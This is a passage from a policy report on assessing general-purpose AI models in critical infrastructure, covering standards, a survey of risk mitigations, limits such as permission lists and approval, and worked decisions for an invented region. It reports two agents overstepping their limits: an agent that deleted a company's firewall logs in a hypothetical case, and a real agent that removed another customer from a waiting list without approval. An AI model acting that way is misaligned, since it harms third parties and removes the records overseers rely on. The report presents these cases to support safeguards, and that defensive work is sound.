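American operators rely more on contracts and voluntary standards. In April 2026 the standards agency NIST announced plans for a guide to AI in critical infrastructure, based on its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note, outlines the plans. The guide is meant to help operators choose ways of managing risk and state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. This could be very useful to a small water company or hospital that doesn't know what to ask for.

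The note's examples include monitoring systems that detect when conditions move outside the range engineers have verified, and diagnostic assistants that use AI bills of materials to give traceable reasons. It also emphasises deterministic behaviour, meaning the same input always produces the same output. General-purpose models often don't behave that way, and the note doesn't discuss them by name. It contains no requirements that an operator could copy into a contract.

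A more ambitious proposal is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside sectors such as energy and healthcare. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has proposed four tests for a new sector: its parts must provide common functions, its disruption must do severe harm, its risks must be poorly managed under existing rules, and it must benefit from coordination.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI passes all four, because a few models support many services and no single company can defend them against hostile states. Designation would give AI a lead federal agency and bring it under a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. The government could also identify the most important companies, share intelligence with them and develop security standards.

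The government turned down similar proposals for space systems and the bioeconomy in 2024. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate sector made no sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. The objection about space seems to apply to AI too. The group replies that space already had regulators for its main functions, while no authority covers AI's risks on a comparable scale. It also points to unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights.

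The reply is fairly persuasive about security, but information technology is already a designated sector and includes much of the same software and equipment. Designation would also do little to address ordinary errors. If a model leaves an allergy out of a letter, that isn't a cyber incident, but the hospital would still need the model's test results.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's closest equivalent is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services and impose security and reporting duties on them. It too covers the security of networks and systems, but not the accuracy of a model's answers.

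China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, but they cover only services offered to the public. They don't apply to a grid company that uses a model just in its own control room.

### What 76 experts thought would work

Suppliers and operators mostly cannot demand incident reports or independent audits, the measures rated highest by experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). The 76 experts rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats such as biological weapons, and discrimination.

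| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Almost two-thirds included independent audits among their ten preferred measures. Several compared incident reporting with the reporting used in aviation, and wanted it to cover near misses. One warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

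The survey collected opinions about the measures and did not test whether they work. It asked participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, which are often the hardest parts in practice. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. About six of the 76 participants worked in industry and eight specialised in critical infrastructure, so the survey is weak evidence of what a control-room manager would find useful. Still, incident reports had strong support for every risk, which is a good reason to ask for them first.

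### Why providers withhold evidence, and some compromises

Model providers have several reasons to keep evidence private. Competitors could learn from details of a model's design and training data. Attackers could use a list of the model's weaknesses, and incident reports may contain other customers' confidential information. A provider may also fear that customers will misread its results. This concern is fair because failure rates vary from site to site.

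These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. An operator rarely needs the weights or the training data. A competitor would gain little from learning that a new version arrives on 1 March, or that the old one failed on 12 of 3,000 medication lists.

For more sensitive evidence, an auditor could examine the full results under a confidentiality agreement and give operators a short statement. The statement should name the model version, describe the tests, give the numbers of cases and failures, and say what the auditor wasn't allowed to see. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, experts who favoured audits also worried about auditors' independence and the lack of standard methods. An auditor that the model provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

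Operators could avoid this by hiring the auditor together. If 200 hospitals split the 2,500 hours needed to check 30,000 hospital letters, each hospital's share would be 12.5 hours. Each would still need to test the product on some of its own patients' records, but on far fewer than if it tested the product alone.

The Code of Practice is another starting point. Its signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days. This access is for assessing systemic risk, so it won't produce an error rate for discharge letters, but an evaluator could test whether one tampered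 document misleads the same model at many grid companies.

Model providers should disclose security flaws in two stages. They could immediately tell operators which products a flaw affects and what to switch off, then release the technical details after fixing it. A grid company, for example, can temporarily disconnect an AI system that advises it on network switching without knowing how the attack works.

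## Deciding what to allow: a worked assessment

Once an operator has its test results, its drill times and whatever evidence its suppliers will provide, it can allow a use, allow it with limits or refuse it for now. Many uses in essential services will probably need limits, so the operator should know how each limit works and where it fails.

### Six limits and their weaknesses

Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment as the default for actions that are safety-critical or irreversible. An operator can combine six limits.

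| Limit | How it works | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The model sees a copy of the data and can't change anything | Wrong advice that a person follows |
| List of permitted actions | Software blocks every action that isn't on the list | A permitted action at the wrong time |
| Human approval | Nothing happens until a named person agrees | Errors that a hurried person approves |
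| Independent safety equipment | A separate device blocks dangerous conditions, whatever the model does | Dangers that its designers didn't foresee |
| Logging | A separate system records what the model read, proposed and did | The harm itself, though the log helps to explain it |
| Undo | Staff can restore the earlier state | Permanent harm, or harm that nobody notices in time |

Independent safety equipment is usually the strongest of these safeguards, because it still works when the model and the person checking it are both wrong. A relief valve opens at a set pressure even if the controller's code is faulty. But the model must have no way to change the valve's setting.

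In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries describe a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent write to all its files so that it can install software updates. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the company's record of attempted break-ins. A list that permitted only approved updates would have blocked the deletion.

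The agencies also advise checking an agent's permissions at every action, not just when it starts, and keeping its logs where it can't alter them. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because a model that mistakes a dangerous action for a harmless one would not ask for approval.

A real incident shows the value of an undo function. An AI agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

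### Guidance on language models and safety

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). This voluntary guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

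The agencies use a standard diagram of industrial networks, the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. AI models that make predictions from sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. The agencies prefer that the industrial network send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent route back in. This would make it harder for an attacker who took over the AI system to reach the equipment.

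They also advise operators to:

- keep a person involved wherever AI could actively control equipment;
- set performance thresholds below which staff return to a system without AI;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails;
- negotiate the right to switch off AI features in a supplier's product;
- ask suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

It is less clear what counts as making a safety decision. The agencies accept that AI may support an operator's decisions, but if an engineer has two minutes to act and nearly always follows the model's advice, the model is in effect making the decision. A planted-error test would show whether this is happening.

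CISA and its partners give a fictional example of an assessment for a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. Missed failures could be much more dangerous, but the example sets no maximum for them, so an operator that copies it should add one.

The University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller method for setting such limits. It is written mainly for companies that develop models, but operators can use several of its recommendations. One is to define unacceptable risk in advance and leave a margin of safety between that threshold and the worst plausible failure. Another is to give a system only the capabilities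 and access it needs. It also lists failures that occur together across critical infrastructure among the factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic.

The same Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

### Five decisions in an invented region

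The region below and all its figures are invented. Five operators each want to use a general-purpose model, and three of their products run on Model A. A test case is "clean" if the current version made no dangerous error in it.

| Use | Authority | Time until harm | Clean test cases | Tested fallback | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control-room adviser | Informs | 2 minutes | 1,200 | 72 hours | A |
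| Rail disruption planner | Drafts | 1 hour | 900 | 24 hours | B |
| Factory code tool | Drafts | Under a second once the code runs | 600 | 80 hours | C |
| Hospital triage summariser | Informs | 30 minutes | 3,000 | 8 hours | A |
| Food ordering agent | Acts alone | 12 hours | 6,000 | 4 hours | A |

**The railway can allow its planner.** After a breakdown, the planner drafts a new timetable, which a dispatcher edits and adopts. By the 3/*n* rule, 900 cases without a dangerous error support only an upper limit of 1 in 300 on the rate of such errors. But the signalling system stops two trains from entering the same section of track, whatever the timetable, and conventional software rejects driver shifts that are too long. The worst likely result is a crowded train stuck between stations, which the dispatcher would have time to deal with. The planner needs no new limits as long as nobody connects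 it to the signals.

**The factory can allow its code tool with limits.** The tool has the weakest test results of the five, and a bad program could close a press on someone's hand, but the press has a switch that cuts its power whenever the guard is open, and the controller's code can't override it. The factory should keep the tool disconnected from the controllers and not use it to write code for safety equipment. An engineer should load each program only after a model checker has found no violations and the press has run the program slowly with nobody nearby.

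**The grid company should not yet use the AI adviser for live switching.** The adviser gave no dangerous advice in 1,200 simulated major faults, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 400 on how often it would. Engineers caught 80% of the planted errors in a control-room exercise, so a dangerous step could still get through as often as once in 2,000 cases. The company will accept no more than 1 in 10,000, which is about how often its engineers choose a dangerous step without the adviser.

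The adviser could meet that standard if it handled 6,000 simulated faults without an error, or if engineers caught 96% of its errors. Until then, the company can use it to find written procedures. If the engineers made dangerous mistakes in one of every 1,000 cases without help, refusing the adviser would be much harder to justify, because they might do better with it.

**The hospital can allow its triage summariser with limits.** The tool condenses a patient's records and ambulance notes for the nurse who decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor. It made no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases, which supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its rate of such errors. With the original notes open beside the summary, nurses caught 45 of 50 planted errors (90%). That leaves one uncaught dangerous error in 10,000 patients, and the hospital will accept one in 5,000. The limits are that the tool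 must not suggest how urgent a case is and the original notes must stay on the screen.

**The food distributor can allow its ordering agent with restrictions.** The agent has the best test results, with an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on dangerous errors, but it also has the most authority. Hospitals, care homes and schools send 150 of the distributor's 1,000 orders a day. If the agent processed those alone, it could make up to 27 dangerous errors a year, such as ignoring an allergy.

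A clerk should therefore approve these orders, after conventional software has compared them with each customer's allergy requirements. If the software misses one error in 100, only about one dangerous order every four years would depend on the clerk noticing it. At 15 orders an hour, the clerk would have four minutes for each. The agent can process orders from restaurants and shops on its own if they contain no allergy instructions and staff can cancel them until the lorries leave.

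### When Model A disappears for 19 days

Suppose a government order makes Model A unavailable for 19 days, about as long as the suspension of June 2026. The railway and the factory are unaffected. The grid company loses only a search tool, because it never allowed the live advice.

The hospital sees about 220 emergency patients a day. Without summaries, nurses need four more minutes for each patient, which adds nearly 15 hours of work a day. They managed an eight-hour drill by working harder, but they couldn't do that for 19 days. The hospital can still allow the tool, but it needs either an agreement for about two extra nursing shifts a day or a second model that it has already tested.

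The distributor's decision changes from "allow with limits" to "refuse for now". It receives 100 orders an hour, and its remaining clerks can enter 30 by hand. If they start with the 15 from hospitals, care homes and schools, they have time for only 15 of the other 85. Shops' stock could last a few days, but not 19. The distributor should not rely on the agent for all its orders until it has tested a second model and reserved capacity on it. The testing could be quick because software can check the results on the 6,000 saved orders.

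### When a regulator looks at all five together

Suppose the hospital and the distributor both choose Model B as their backup. If Model A disappears, they and the railway will all depend on Model B, just when Model A's other customers are moving to it too. Each operator has tested its own plan, and each plan seems sensible by itself, so only someone who sees all the plans would notice the shared dependence.

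The operators can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose the hospital uses a local abbreviation for nut allergies in both its patient notes and its kitchen orders, and a new version of Model A misreads it. With both error rates at their upper limits, independent errors in a summary and an order would coincide once in two million cases. If a tenth of the ordering agent's errors came from a cause that also affects the summariser, they would coincide about once in 20,000 cases.

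The regulator could respond with three requirements:

1. The hospital and the distributor use different backups, and neither uses Model B.
2. Ordinary software copies allergies from the hospital's records into both the triage screen and the kitchen order, so that no model has to interpret them.
3. Operators adopt new versions of Model A at least two weeks apart, except for urgent security fixes.

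A storm could also disrupt the grid, the trains and food deliveries while sending more people to hospital. Each operator ran its drill on an ordinary day, so the regulator should organise a joint drill.

The distributor could fairly object that it must pay more because of choices the hospital and the railway made. The regulator can reduce the cost by asking the operator with the lowest switching costs to switch. A bigger difficulty is that separate bodies usually supervise electricity, railways, hospitals and food. They would have to share their operators' inventories and backup plans to find problems like these.

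### One uncertain number

The decision about the triage summariser depends heavily on how many errors nurses catch. The table varies only that number.

| Errors that nurses catch | Dangerous errors that get through | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1 in 25,000 | Allow with limits |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | Allow with limits |
| 80% | 1 in 5,000 | Only just acceptable |
| 70% | 1 in 3,300 | Refuse for now |

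With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and the tool would pass at some rates in that range and fail at others. A hospital that wanted the margin of safety Barrett and colleagues recommend would plant another 150 errors before using the tool. If nurses caught 180 of the 200 in total, the plausible range would narrow to about 85% to 93%, and the tool would pass throughout that range.

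Planting more errors would be much less useful to the railway, because its main protection is the signalling system. An operator should spend its testing budget on measurements that could change a decision.

### Why a single score misleads

Adding up scores can mislead at this stage, as it can in the first ranking. Suppose an assessor scores the grid adviser and the ordering agent out of 10 on each of four criteria, with higher scores for lower risk.

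| Criterion | Grid adviser | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | 8 | 2 |
| Time to react | 1 | 7 |
| Test results | 5 | 7 |
| Tested fallback | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 18 |

The adviser gets the better total, although only its mistakes could electrocute someone within minutes. Its long fallback earns 10 points but doesn't prevent wrong advice while the adviser is working. The company could also raise a failing total by running more drills, without preventing any dangerous recommendations.

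Different weights might correct this example, but a high score on one criterion could still hide a dangerous weakness in another. Setting a minimum for each criterion is safer, and recording which one a use fails shows the operator what to fix. Scoring each use separately would also miss the backup they share. Barrett and colleagues list factors that make harm worse but do not combine them into a number. They say a later version may include a scoring system.

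### When to assess again

A decision applies to a particular version of a model, with particular permissions and staff. Barrett and colleagues advise planning for events that should prompt a new assessment, such as a safeguard that stops working as expected, a near miss or an unexpected advance in AI. For operators of essential services, a practical list would be:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
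| New model version, instructions or data source, or a model's return after a suspension | The saved test cases, before staff rely on the product again |
| More authority or a new kind of task | The whole assessment |
| Reviewers approve faster or almost never reject anything | The planted-error test |
| A near miss, including at another operator that uses the model | Tests with similar cases |
| Attackers gain a new technique or a more capable model | The security tests |
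| Staff who know the fallback leave | The fallback drill |
| Another essential service adopts the same model or backup | The regulator's joint assessment |

The operator should define in advance which events would immediately stop the use. If the triage summariser made a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000, nurses would notice about 1.4 errors a week. At that rate, six or more in a week would happen by chance less than once in 300 weeks, so six is a reasonable threshold for suspending the tool. The operator should also suspend it after serious harm to even one patient.

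The nurse in charge should be able to switch the tool off without asking anyone. Switching it back on should require a new assessment. The hospital can then restore the tool in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise for AI agents. The hospital could start with one shift on which nurses read the full notes before they see the summary.
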